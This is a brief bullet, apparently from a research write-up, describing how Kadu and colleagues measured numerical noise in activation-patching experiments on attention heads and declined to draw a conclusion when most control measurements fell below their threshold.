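- **A limit below which results count as unresolved.** Kadu and colleagues reran their patches in a different order and batch size to measure numerical noise. Only 111 of 268 measurements on control heads exceeded ten times that noise, so they drew no conclusion about whether the interaction was larger in the heads they were studying.
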